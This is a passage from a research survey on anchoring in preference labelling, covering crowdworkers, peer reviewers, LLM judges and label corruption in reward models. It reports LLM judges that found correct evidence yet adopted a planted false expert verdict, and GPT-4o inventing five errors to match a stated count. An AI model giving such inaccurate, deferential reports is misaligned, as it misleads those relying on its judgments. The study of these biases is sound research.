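To find out whether annotators give a suggestion too much weight, researchers need questions with known answers. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had crowdworkers judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were factually accurate, and compared their answers with high-quality human labels. The researchers, mostly at Google DeepMind, had also built an AI fact-checker. Their main comparison used 280 sentences on which the checker had low confidence. The checker was right on 60.5% of these, while unaided crowdworkers were right on about 69%.

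Separate groups saw different parts of the checker's output. When the checker was right, people who saw its verdict did better than people working alone. When it was wrong, people who saw the verdict with its reasoning or stated confidence did significantly worse than people working alone. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out. People who saw only the verdict also did somewhat worse when the checker was wrong, but the difference was not statistically significant.

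The best version left out the checker's verdict and showed people only the search results and quotations it had found. When the checker was right, these people were right 79% of the time, compared with 71% for unaided people. When the checker was wrong, they did no worse than unaided people (64% compared with 62%). Showing people two complete outputs that argued for opposite verdicts also kept them from being misled when the checker was wrong, but they no longer benefited when it was right.

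Anyone who listens to a fallible adviser will sometimes follow it into an error, so doing worse on the checker's mistakes doesn't prove anchoring. Overall accuracy is a better test, because people who weigh advice properly shouldn't end up less accurate than if they had ignored it. In the first round, no display that included the checker's verdict significantly changed overall accuracy. Jain and colleagues later repeated part of the experiment after the pool of crowdworkers had gained practice, and unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75% to 83%. In this round, showing the complete output, with verdict and confidence, lowered the odds of a correct answer by about 27% compared with unaided judgment.

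This is stronger evidence of excessive influence than a shift in labels alone, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the verdict, because the complete output also contained the checker's reasoning. A persuasive bad argument can mislead someone who would have resisted a bare "inaccurate". *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* raises this concern about raters whom an assistant has "spoon-fed" an answer and a persuasive explanation. This suggests that in preference labelling, showing a model-written analysis beside the responses, as RedNote does for its annotators, could be riskier than showing a plain rank.

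### What it costs to disagree

The design of the form also affects how often reviewers reject a label. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. Each screen gave a value "according to the AI" and asked whether it was correct. The researchers had chosen the values themselves and planted errors in some. Half the participants only had to mark a value as incorrect, while the other half also had to type in the right one.

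People who had to supply the right value made fewer corrections. They let more errors through but rejected fewer correct values, and their overall accuracy was about the same (68% against 66%). Many review systems also make rejecting take more effort than approving. If a reviewer can approve a preference label with one click but must write a paragraph to overturn it, approvals will partly reflect the effort saved.

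A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made little difference, and neither did showing three wrong values in a row at the start. Participants who had expressed more favourable views of AI in a survey a week earlier missed more errors than sceptics did. A team whose annotators mostly like AI might therefore find that they defer more than other annotators using the same form, though the link between attitudes and missed errors is a correlation.

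Whether participants caught an error depended most on the kind of error. They caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and 77% of values from the wrong cell of the table, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the reporting rules. Comparing two answers usually calls for the kind of judgment needed to catch that last group. However, every participant saw a suggested value, so the experiment can't show how many of the missed errors people would have made without one.

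### A false record of one's own choice

All of these annotators saw a label before they answered. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wenbin Wu showed annotators a label after they answered, using preference comparisons. Fifty crowdworkers each read 20 pairs of AI responses from Anthropic's early dialogue data and chose the better one. After about half of the choices, Wu showed them a single response on a new page, under the words "You selected this response as the better one", and asked for a justification. Four times per person, the response shown was the one the participant had just rejected.

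Participants objected on only 18 of the 200 swapped trials, or 9%. Thirty-nine of the 50 participants never objected. One participant chose a response that explained why Lucifer is called the morning star by linking the name to the planet Venus. The page then presented the rejected response, which wrongly describes Lucifer itself as a planet, and the participant praised it for providing "specific and accurate information".

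That participant was not typical. In 42 of the 200 justifications (21%), people drew on the content of the response they had rejected. In 69 (34.5%), they described the one they had chosen, and another 71 were too vague to match to either. Nine people who had never objected described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards, so not everyone who stayed silent had missed it. Language models first coded the justifications, and Wu reports checking the content classifications by hand.

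Participants' failure to object matters for quality control whatever its cause. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 preference labels are reversed because of misclicks or a software fault, and the team shows annotators their recorded choices so that they can object. If they object as rarely as Wu's participants did, the team will find four or five of the 50, so a signed-off label will be hardly more trustworthy than an unchecked one. Most review pages would probably catch more errors, because Wu's page hid the other response, carried no A or B labels and asked people to explain the choice rather than verify it.

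Weak preferences may explain part of the result, since participants in the memory study often changed their choices within three days without interference. Someone who barely preferred one response has little reason to be surprised by a record that lists the other as their choice.

Wu measured whether participants objected to a false record of their choice, which is different from whether the record changed their judgment. The experiment does not test anchoring, because participants chose before they saw the record and never compared the pair again. A test of anchoring would show both responses again and ask for a new choice, with a correct record, a false record or no record on the screen. Wu cites research by Johansson and colleagues (2014) that did ask people to choose again, using photographs of faces, and found that false feedback about a choice influenced later choices. If text comparisons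 work the same way, a mistaken record could produce a second label that seems to confirm it.

### Numbers beside the two options

The experiment closest to showing people an earlier score while they compare two options used a simulated driving game. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) taught participants that the vehicle loses a point for each move, gains one for a coin and gains 50 for reaching its goal. Participants then watched pairs of short clips and chose the one that showed better behaviour.

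The researchers randomly assigned people to three versions of the page. One showed the points the vehicle earned in each clip, another showed each clip's regret (how far the vehicle's moves fell short of the best possible play), and the third showed no numbers. Points and regret can rank two clips in opposite orders, for instance when one vehicle earns more in the short run while the other drives straight towards its goal. After filtering, 39, 43 and 42 people remained in the three groups, each with 35 to 50 choices.

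Participants used the numbers without being told to. In both groups that saw numbers, the displayed quantity predicted choices significantly better than it did in the group that saw none. The significance tests seem to count every choice as a separate observation, although each person made dozens, so they probably overstate the certainty. Another of the researchers' experiments changed only the wording of the question, which also shifted preferences in some conditions.

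Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues calculated these numbers from the game's actual scoring rules, so participants who relied on them were using correct information. This influence often improved the data. Reward functions fitted to choices from the groups that saw numbers usually led to near-optimal driving more often than those fitted to the control group's choices. An earlier ranking of chatbot answers differs because no comparable calculation exists for their quality, and a score left by a hurried colleague or an earlier reward model may be wrong. Showing some participants false numbers would have revealed how far people follow a score they should ignore.

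### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to randomly vary whether people see an earlier score or ranking while choosing between two AI outputs. Researchers have tested how earlier scores affect language-model judges, as in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), but not how they affect the human annotators whose labels those judges imitate.

A team could show annotators a ranking of each pair and let a coin toss decide which output it puts first. On the linear reading, the share of annotators choosing A would be exactly λ higher when the ranking puts A first than when it puts B first, so the team wouldn't need to know which output is better. About 400 comparisons in each group would detect a λ of 0.1 four times out of five, though somewhat more would be needed if each annotator labels many pairs. The experiment would cost little, since this is a small fraction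 of the comparisons in a dataset like HelpSteer2-Preference.

The experiment would need to control what annotators believe about the ranking's source. If they think it comes from a skilled colleague, following it is reasonable, and the measured λ will include that trust. If they know it was decided by a coin flip, any remaining influence is anchoring, as with Tversky and Kahneman's wheel. Running both versions would separate trust from anchoring, and a third group that sees no ranking would provide ordinary labels for comparison.

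## Randomised trials in peer review: experts who know an earlier verdict

In peer review, several researchers read and score a paper before a scientific conference accepts it. This is closer to preference labelling than football polls are, because reviewers read long, difficult texts, often disagree, and cannot look up the right score. They also frequently know an earlier verdict, such as their own first score, a colleague's score or a rejection by another conference. Computer science conferences regularly run experiments on their reviewers, for instance on hiding authors' identities, but Boudreau's review of randomised experiments (revised January 2026) describes the causal evidence on peer review as limited.

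Four experiments bear on earlier verdicts, and at first sight their results conflict.

### A reviewer's own first score

Many conferences let authors reply to their reviews, and authors often complain that the scores barely change. At the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2016, about 10% of reviews changed score after the replies. Reviewers may have been anchored to their first scores, or the replies may have been unconvincing. To separate these explanations, Liu, Jecmen and colleagues gave reviewers new evidence that clearly improved the paper (*Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review*, 2023).

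The researchers recruited 108 computer scientists, nearly all PhD students, for what they described as a study of new media in papers. Everyone reviewed the same invented paper about a tool that flags untrustworthy products in online shops. An animated chart presented its main result. For the 54 people in the control group, the animation worked and showed a rating climbing from 2.21 to 2.63 on a five-point scale. For the other 54, it stayed frozen on the first frame, which showed a rating of 2.23. After this second group submitted their scores, the experimenter pretended to discover a technical fault, asked them to reload the page and invited them to revise their reviews. Reviewers had no reason to hold the fault against the paper, because its authors hadn't caused it.

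Without anchoring, the revised scores should look like the control group's. Liu and colleagues compared the groups with a statistic called A. Draw one score C from the control group and one score R from the other group:

$$A = P(C > R) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(C = R)$$

A value of 0.5 means that neither group tends to score higher, and a value of 1 means that every control score is higher. They applied it to the overall score and to the "evaluation" score, which covers how well the evidence supports the conclusions:

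| Score | A (95% interval) | Group mean | Control mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluation (1–4), first | 0.64 (0.54–0.73) | 1.91 | 2.35 |
| Evaluation, revised | 0.49 (0.38–0.59) | 2.39 | 2.35 |
| Overall (1–10), first | 0.59 (0.48–0.69) | 5.52 | 6.04 |
| Overall, revised | 0.50 (0.40–0.61) | 5.91 | 6.04 |

The frozen chart lowered the first evaluation scores (p = 0.0096). After the revision, neither score differed significantly from the control group's (p = 0.61 for both).

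The trial could have missed a large effect, especially on the overall score. The frozen chart lowered the average overall score by 0.52 points, and 0.13 points of that gap remained after the revision. On the linear reading, this is an anchoring weight λ of 0.25. But the scores varied so widely that the 95% interval for the remaining gap runs from about −0.44 to 0.70, which includes both no anchoring and complete anchoring. A gap would have had to be about 0.7 points for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting it, and the frozen chart had initially caused a gap of only 0.52. Liu and colleagues had planned to detect a gap of 0.25 points, but their reviewers disagreed more than the reviewers at the real conference they had used for planning.

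The evaluation score is more informative. If nobody had revised it, A would have stayed near 0.64, outside the final interval, so complete anchoring is unlikely. But a λ of 0.5 would put A at about 0.57, which still fits the data.

Of the 54 reviewers who saw the corrected chart, 39 left their overall score unchanged. The control group's scores show that the better result was worth only half a point on average, so stubbornness isn't needed to explain why many reviewers kept their scores.

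Anchoring may also depend on how confident reviewers are. Among confident reviewers, revised scores and control scores both averaged 6.00. Among unconfident reviewers, revised scores averaged 5.62 and control scores 6.15, as anchoring would predict, but each group had only 13 such reviewers, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

### A rejection by another conference

In *Prior and Prejudice*, Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues (2020) tested the effect of knowing somebody else's verdict. To recruit reviewers for the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), they invited students and recent graduates to review one paper each. Those who wrote good reviews would become reviewers for the conference. The 133 participants reviewed 19 unpublished papers, each with a short author checklist on its first page. For a random half of the participants, the checklist included a statement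 that NeurIPS had rejected the paper in 2019.

Reviewers who saw this notice gave overall scores 0.78 points lower on a ten-point scale (95% interval 0.24 to 1.30). They also gave lower scores for quality, clarity and significance, but the drop in originality scores was not statistically significant. They were as confident in their scores as the other reviewers.

The notice was the same on all 19 papers, so it had no connection with their quality. But the reviewers did not know this, and a real rejection would justify a somewhat lower score. For a rough estimate of how much lower, suppose a conference accepts the top fifth of papers and its judgments have a correlation of 0.7 with true quality. Because most submissions are rejected, the average rejected paper is then only 0.25 standard deviations worse than the average submission. If one standard deviation of quality corresponds to 1.5 points,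 the notice justifies a drop of less than 0.4 points, and reading the paper should reduce this further. The observed drop was about twice as large, so part of it was probably anchoring, although a drop at the lower end of the interval could be fully justified.

At a competitive conference, a drop of this size could decide a paper's fate. Stelmakh and colleagues cite figures from ICML 2012, where papers averaging 2.67 on a four-point scale were six times as likely to be accepted as papers averaging 2.33. With three reviewers, that is a difference of one point from one person. (Some of those papers were presumably better, so the scores alone may not explain the whole difference.)

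### Colleagues' scores

Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues, in *Social Influence among Experts*, studied 277 medical school faculty members assessing 47 short research proposals. Each reviewer first gave a proposal an overall score from 1 to 8. Most then saw a range of scores, such as "2–5", supposedly from other reviewers. The researchers had invented these ranges and placed each entirely above or below the reviewer's own score. Reviewers changed their scores in 47% of these reviews, usually by one point and in all but one case towards the invented scores. In 30 control reviews, reviewers saw only their own scores again, and none changed them.

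The size of the changes suggests that reviewers were more attached to their own scores than prone to herding, even though 47% changed them. The average change was about half a point, including reviewers who made no change. Someone who gave a 6 and saw "2–5" was 2.5 points from the middle of the range, so a half-point change would give the colleagues' scores a weight of only 0.2. If the range had come from three equally competent people, the best weight would have been 0.75. Teplitskiy and colleagues also conclude that reviewers gave the other scores too little weight, much as football voters stayed too close to their own ballots.

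Reviewers responded more to criticism than to praise. They changed very high scores 64% of the time and very low ones only 24% of the time. *Conservatism Gets Funded?* (Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2021) added a second competition, with grants of up to $50,000. In both competitions, reviewers who saw lower scores from colleagues lowered their own by more than reviewers who saw higher scores raised theirs. Written comments from the second competition suggest that this happened because reviewers who saw lower scores looked for more weaknesses. If annotators do the same, an undeserved low score will do more harm than an undeserved high one, and a single λ will not describe both effects.

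### The first person to speak

The four researchers behind the rejection experiment, joined by Charvi Rastogi, also tested whether the reviewer who opens a discussion sways the others. In *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions* (Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues, 2020), they selected 1,544 borderline ICML papers on which the reviewers disagreed. For about half of the papers, chosen at random, they asked the most favourable reviewer to start the discussion and later asked the most critical one to contribute. For the rest, they reversed the order. Enough reviewers complied for the two groups to differ. On a six-point scale, the reviewers who opened the discussions had given an average initial score of 4.03 in the first group and 2.76 in the second.

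Herding would have raised the acceptance rate in the first group. That rate was 21%, against 25% in the second group, and the difference was not statistically significant (95% interval −8 to +1 percentage points). Average scores rose by 0.01 in both groups, and the data are consistent with a difference between the groups of at most about 0.04 points.

Reviewers did influence one another: whoever spoke first, the spread of scores on each paper shrank by about a fifth as reviewers moved towards the average of the initial scores. But closer agreement need not mean better judgment. Stelmakh and colleagues cite a study of hospital care by Hofer and colleagues (2000), in which pairs of reviewers agreed more after a discussion but did not agree any better with reviewers from other pairs. Annotators who discuss two responses until they reach a consensus, as in the Cheems project, could also be agreeing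 more with each other without agreeing any better with other annotators.

### Reviews written by language models

Some conferences now also give reviewers an AI review. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a pilot at the AAAI conference in which most reviewers reported that the AI review had not changed their evaluation. Such reports are weak evidence, because people often fail to notice what has influenced them. In a study in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people used the same AI critique to rate a paper and gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The study suggests anchoring as a possible explanation, but four ratings cannot establish it.

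In *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) report a much larger trial that compared ICML reviewers who could use language models with reviewers who could not. Average scores were almost identical (3.32 and 3.31). The trial did not test the effect of knowing an earlier verdict, because the permissive policy allowed help only with understanding papers and polishing text, and reviewers were not supposed to see a machine's verdict. In a later survey, 36.5% of the reviewers under this policy admitted to a forbidden use.

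Anchoring to AI reviewers' verdicts could be harmful. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) reports that AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with one another but only 0.15 with human scores.

### Why the results differ

The four main experiments differ in several ways at once:

| Earlier verdict | When reviewers learned it | Reviewers | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
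| Their own score | When they gave it | Mostly PhD students | None detected |
| A conference's rejection | Before reading | Students and recent graduates | 0.78 of 10 points lower |
| Colleagues' scores | After scoring | Medical faculty | About 0.5 of 8 points towards them |
| A colleague's opening comment | After scoring | Conference reviewers | None detected |

The source of the earlier verdict cannot explain the pattern alone, since other people's verdicts had an effect in two experiments but not in the third. Teplitskiy and colleagues also told some reviewers that the other scores came from people in their own field and others that the scores came from people in a different field, but this made no difference. Authority may matter more than field, since a student may assume that a NeurIPS panel knows better.

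The strength of the new evidence may better explain why people seemed to abandon their own first scores in one experiment and stayed close to them in another. In the first, the corrected chart removed the reason for the low score, and reviewers could see exactly what had been wrong. In the second, reviewers saw a range of scores from strangers, which was easier to dismiss because it showed disagreement but gave no argument. The result on discussions is also less surprising given that ICML reviewers could already read one another's reviews. The opening comment often added little, so even perfectly rational reviewers would have had no reason to follow it.

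Inexperience doesn't explain these findings well. Students took part in both of the first two experiments, which had different results, and professors changed their scores too. The most highly cited tenth of the professors changed theirs about 24 percentage points less often than the others. This reluctance doesn't seem to reflect better judgment, because highly cited reviewers' initial scores were no closer to the other reviewers' average.

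Timing is a plausible explanation that fits the results well. Only the rejection notice reached people before they read the paper, when it could still affect how they read it. The lower clarity scores also suggest this effect, because readers can judge clarity directly and hardly need another conference's opinion. In the other experiments, reviewers already had a score of their own to defend. However, none of the experiments established that timing was the cause, because none showed the same verdict to some people before reading and to others afterwards.

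### Which of these situations annotators are in

An annotator who sees a ranking next to two unread outputs is in much the same position as the reviewers who saw the rejection notice. When Stelmakh and colleagues compared reviews of the same paper, the review by someone who had seen the notice was more favourable 42% of the time, counting ties as half. If a low earlier rank had the same effect on one of two equally good outputs, that output would win 42% of comparisons and score 0.32 lower on the Bradley-Terry scale. The 95% interval for the reviewers' 42% runs from 32% to 52%, so the true effect could be much larger or absent. Annotators may be easier to sway than reviewers, who had weeks to write one review, or harder to sway, because annotators can compare the two outputs directly.

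The HelpSteer2-Preference annotators scored each output before comparing the two, and knew only their own earlier verdict. They received nothing like the corrected chart between the two steps, so we can infer little about them from the first experiment. They are more like Teplitskiy's control group, who saw their own scores again and changed none of them. An annotator's preference may agree with their scores only because they saw no reason to reconsider.

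A quality-control checker who sees a colleague's label before judging a pair resembles the students who saw the rejection notice. A checker who labels the pair before seeing the colleague's label is more like the medical faculty, and is more likely to give that label too little weight than too much.

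## Experiments on language models used as judges

Many developers now use a language model instead of a person to score or compare outputs, and train other models on the results. If an earlier score changes the model's judgment, it changes the preference data directly. Human annotators may also see the model's judgment, and the crowdworkers who saw GPT-4's suggestions adopted most of them.

Language models are also convenient to experiment on because they keep nothing from one call to the next unless it is in the prompt. Researchers can have a model score the same text thousands of times, with and without showing it an earlier score, whereas a person would remember the text after scoring it once.

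### A random earlier score

In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues at the communications company Infobip tested eight judge models for anchoring bias. The judges scored 20 fixed texts, five each for summarising, code review, creative writing and factual questions. Another model had written the texts to be competent but not outstanding. Scores ran from 0 to 5, and a score of 4 counted as acceptable.

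In the first condition, the prompt contained only the task, the text and the scoring guide. In the second, it also described the text as a revision. In the third, it added an attempt number and an earlier score, which the researchers had drawn at random from between 0 and 3.99. They collected 185,271 valid scores. The table compares the third condition with the first:

| Judge | Change in mean score (95% interval) | Change in share accepted (percentage points) |
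| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.706 (−1.139 to −0.245) | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 (−0.457 to −0.361) | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 (−0.326 to −0.221) | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.254 (−0.298 to −0.208) | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.233 (−0.324 to −0.150) | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.072 (−0.130 to −0.001) | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.025 (−0.050 to −0.001) | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.009 (−0.054 to 0.038) | +4.2 |

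Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores, though the drop was tiny for two of them. Scores for code review fell by only 0.05 on average, compared with 0.28 to 0.34 for the other three types of text.

The drop can't be attributed to the earlier score alone, because the third prompt also contained an attempt number and a differently worded block of metadata. Separating these effects would require the same block with an irrelevant number in place of the earlier score. The revision notice probably contributed to the drop too. On one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1's mean score was 5.00 with no metadata, 4.80 with the notice and 4.36 with the full block. Every earlier score was also below the acceptance mark, so the experiment can't show whether the judge was pulled towards the number or was generally harsher on work that had already failed once.

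### Does the size of the number matter?

Kapetanovic and colleagues repeated the creative-writing test with earlier scores of 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.9. GPT-4.1 put a 93% probability on a score beginning with 5 when the prompt left out the metadata, but almost 100% on a score beginning with 4 when it included any of the four earlier scores. The researchers conclude that the presence of an earlier score mattered more than its size, at least for this model and text. Llama 3.2 3B partly showed the same pattern, but two larger Llama models did not.

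This evidence is weaker than it looks. A mean of 4.36 implies that GPT-4.1 was giving scores such as 4.2 or 4.5, and the probability of the first digit can't show whether the decimals followed the earlier score. On a summary that the researchers used for another test, the size of the earlier score clearly did matter, with each extra point raising GPT-4.1's own score by 0.27.

The linear model of anchoring fits that summary rather well. The four earlier scores averaged about 2.5, 1.8 below the 4.25 that GPT-4.1 gave without metadata. A drop of 0.43 therefore implies an anchoring weight λ of about 0.24, close to the 0.27 implied by the slope.

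### Wrong labels from a working system

The same researchers took 441 items from a system that checks messaging campaigns for compliance. People had labelled each item as compliant, drifting or prohibited, and an older classifier had mislabelled 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.62% of these errors when the prompt included no earlier label and 22.97% when the prompt described the task as a revision, but only 11.26% when the prompt included the classifier's wrong label.

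The classifier had been right about the other 219 items, so the researchers gave each a randomly chosen wrong label. GPT-4.1 had judged 167 of these items correctly on its own. With the wrong label in the prompt, it switched to that label on 17 of those 167, or 10.18%.

On the linear reading, λ was 0.46 in the first group, where agreement with the wrong label rose from 65.8% to 81.5%, but only 0.08 in the second, where it rose from 11.4% to 18.7%. The first group's labels were presumably more convincing, because they were mistakes that a real classifier had made and that GPT-4.1 often made unprompted. The items in that group were probably harder as well. If preference data behave the same way, reviewers will leave an earlier reward model's plausible mistakes uncorrected more often than random ones.

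### Reasoning and warnings

Kapetanovic and colleagues tried two remedies on GPT-4.1. One prompt told it to analyse each criterion separately before scoring. The other warned it to disregard earlier scores, attempt numbers and revision notices. Neither reduced the drop on the summary:

| Prompt | Score without metadata | Score with metadata | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 4.25 | 3.82 | −0.43 |
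| Step-by-step reasoning | 4.46 | 3.83 | −0.63 |
| Warning | 4.50 | 4.04 | −0.46 |

The warning stopped the score from following the earlier score, as the slope fell from 0.27 to about zero. But the text still scored almost half a point lower when the metadata was present.

The warning worked better on the compliance items. With it, GPT-4.1 judged 74.4% of the second group correctly whether or not it saw the random wrong label. The warning was less effective against the classifier's own mistakes, of which GPT-4.1 corrected 29.7% without seeing the label and 22.5% when it saw the label.

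Reasoning did not reliably weaken the label's influence. In the first group, reasoning raised the share of errors corrected, but showing the label still cut that share from 36.9% to 22.5%. In the second group, reasoning made GPT-4.1 less accurate even when there was no label.

### Newer judges and pairwise choices

The models in that study are no longer the strongest available. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested more recent ones on a task much closer to preference labelling. They took 439 questions from public preference datasets, each with a preferred and a rejected answer, and added a sentence claiming that 60% to 90% of people thought the rejected answer was better. They also sent each unchanged prompt twice so they could subtract the changes that occur by chance.

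The false claim of a majority changed 15 verdicts in 100 beyond chance for GPT-3.5 Turbo, but only one to six for five models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Putting a famous model's name on the rejected answer and an old, weak model's name on the preferred one had a similarly small effect, although the prompt told the judges not to favour particular names. GPT-4o, from 2024, was already resistant to a claimed majority, changing only three verdicts in 100.

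Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. These are far cheaper, so developers may well use them to label data in bulk. Two of them, both built on Qwen3.8-27B, changed 26 and 27 verdicts in 100 under the false majority, compared with six for Qwen3.8-27B itself.

Across most of the tests, irrelevant cues reversed 30% of the verdicts that a typed decision model had given with a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those given with a probability above 0.9. This fits with anchoring, which would be expected to reverse weak preferences most easily.

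*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) found much larger effects. The judges decided whether an AI agent had completed a task, such as moving a database, and could run code and inspect the results. A false note at the start of the prompt said that a domain expert had already reviewed the work. The note always gave the opposite of the verdict the judge had reached without it. It overturned up to 40% of correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the dataset.

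The two Claude judges in the experiment, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, changed correct verdicts more often on runs where they investigated for longer. A panel of three models, including Opus 4.7 itself, compared the transcripts. It classified 67% to 75% of the two judges' reversals as cases where the judge found the right evidence and stated the right conclusion, but then gave the expert's verdict anyway.

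The source of the claim may explain part of the difference between the two studies. When Brown and colleagues varied the note for Sonnet 4.6, a domain expert's opinion had the largest effect and an earlier language-model judge's the smallest, and confident wording had more effect than hedged wording. A note that named a reviewer but gave no opinion had about the same effect as an unrelated note of the same length, so the opinion itself was what influenced the judge. An unexplained percentage of "people" is a weaker claim than an expert's confident finding.

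Without a warning, the note overturned 18% of Sonnet 4.6's correct verdicts and corrected 30% of its wrong ones. A one-line warning reduced these shares to 5% and 12%. For a judge that is right 80% of the time, these figures imply a net loss of about eight correct verdicts in 100 without the warning and two with it. Real reviewers are right more often than a note designed to contradict the judge, so in practice a warning would prevent more useful corrections.

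It is unclear whether stronger models generally anchor less. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) cites two studies in which reasoning models were less susceptible and another in which stronger GPT models remained anchored despite instructions to ignore the anchor. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) reports anchoring in all ten models it tested, with shifts of 9.6 points for Claude Fable 5, 26.0 for Claude Opus 5 and 45.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but these agents were searching for information rather than judging outputs.

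### Anchoring or obedience?

A language model may repeat a number because the prompt seems to require it. Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, asked six models to find the grammatical errors in 123 short passages. Some prompts stated an error count that was two higher than the true count, and others stated one that was two lower. This difference of four shifted the counts from four GPT and Claude models by 3.3 to 3.7 errors, a λ of 0.82 to 0.94. The counts from two Gemini models shifted by about 0.2 or less, but these models reported too few errors regardless of the prompt.

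In one passage with four errors, GPT-4o found only one real error when it wasn't told how many there were. When told there were six, it listed the same error and made up five more. Yang points out that this could be anchoring, imitation or following instructions. The same doubt applies to part of the Infobip result, although a field marked "Prior score" is less of an instruction than "exactly six errors".

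### Scored examples that improve agreement

Some teams deliberately put an earlier score in the prompt. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) describes showing the judge a scored answer to a different question, to help it use the scale consistently. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) gave the judge an example answer to the same question, with a score from 1 to 5.

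When the example answer had a score between 1 and 4, several of the five judges tended to give the new answer a similar score. An example with full marks changed 35% to 49% of scores compared with no example, yet it produced some of the closest agreement with human scores. A good answer contains information about what the question requires, so a large shift isn't necessarily harmful.

Anchors can also raise agreement by moving scores towards the middle of the human range, which would hide real differences between essays. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) gives this explanation for its essay results. When prompts included anchors, a committee of models came within 3.2 marks of the human benchmark on average, compared with about 13.4 marks without anchors. Expert markers differed from one another by 6.8 marks.

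### The judge's own earlier ratings

A judge that rates many items in one prompt can see its previous ratings. Li and Ding (2026), in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, had three models accept or reject the same 30 research proposals in 200 random orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of proposals that followed a rejection and 66.6% of those that followed an acceptance. The other two models showed the same tendency. This is the opposite of anchoring and resembles what Mathur and colleagues found when crowdworkers chose between two labels.

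Part of the 6.4-point gap, possibly as much as 3.4 points, arises because each proposal appeared once per batch, so accepting a good one left slightly fewer good ones for later. The effect remained when Li and Ding used a statistical model that accounts for each proposal's quality.

Models can also keep an earlier answer to the same question when they should change it. In *DERELAB* (2026), GPT-5.1 was given new information that changed the correct answer partway through a conversation. It kept its first answer in 43% of these conversations on one type of reasoning problem, but in only 5% on another.

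Other participants' opinions can push ratings in either direction. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) had judges rate the same answers with and without the views of six named people. On one set of questions, seeing these views raised Mistral 7B's ratings when all six people were right and lowered them when all six were wrong. The effect was reversed for GPT-5.4-mini and three other models, perhaps because an answer looks better beside six bad ones.

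### Why the numbers do not transfer to people

*Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) found that most of the models it tested were anchored at least as strongly as people, who usually score 0.4 to 0.6 on its index. It is still unclear whether models can stand in for human annotators. The effect on the eight judges in the Infobip study ranged from undetectable to a drop of 0.7 points, and there is no evidence of which judges, if any, resemble a human annotator.

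Language models and people may show similar anchoring for different reasons. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) reports that anchoring in seven recent models went in the same direction as in humans, but four of the five other biases it tested went in the opposite direction. Annotators also remember what they scored yesterday and may distrust a colleague or worry about their pay, whereas a prompt contains none of this unless a researcher includes it.

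Remedies for anchoring in language models may not transfer to human annotators. A warning that works on GPT-4.1 may have no effect on a tired annotator, and a person told to ignore a score might overcorrect.

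## What corrupted labels do to a reward model

A wrong preference label from a person or a language-model judge does harm only if a model learns from it. Researchers usually study this harm by reversing some labels in a preference dataset and training a model on the result. Most reverse labels at random, which imitates anchoring poorly.

### Random swaps

*Aligning to Illusions*, which also describes the experiment with false records of people's choices, includes a detailed test of this kind. Wu swapped the preferred and rejected responses in 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the 160,800 training pairs in Anthropic's early dialogue data. Wu then trained two kinds of reward model on each version, DeBERTa with 86 million parameters and Gemma with 2 billion, and tested them all on the same 8,552 pairs with their original labels.

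The average score gap between preferred and rejected responses shrank steadily as corruption increased. According to Wu's fitted curves, it halved at a swap rate of 16.3% for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma. Accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher score, fell much less at first. These are the figures for DeBERTa:

| Labels swapped | Accuracy lost (percentage points) | Test pairs whose order changed |
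| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.9 | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 | 44% |

With 50% of the labels swapped, the labels contain no information, and accuracy was at chance. Even the unswapped labels were far from perfect, since Anthropic's researchers had agreed with the annotators on only about 63% of pairs.

### Why accuracy barely moves

Suppose a share p of people prefer output A, and a random share s of the labels is then reversed. A now wins with probability

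$$p' = (1-s)\,p + s\,(1-p)$$

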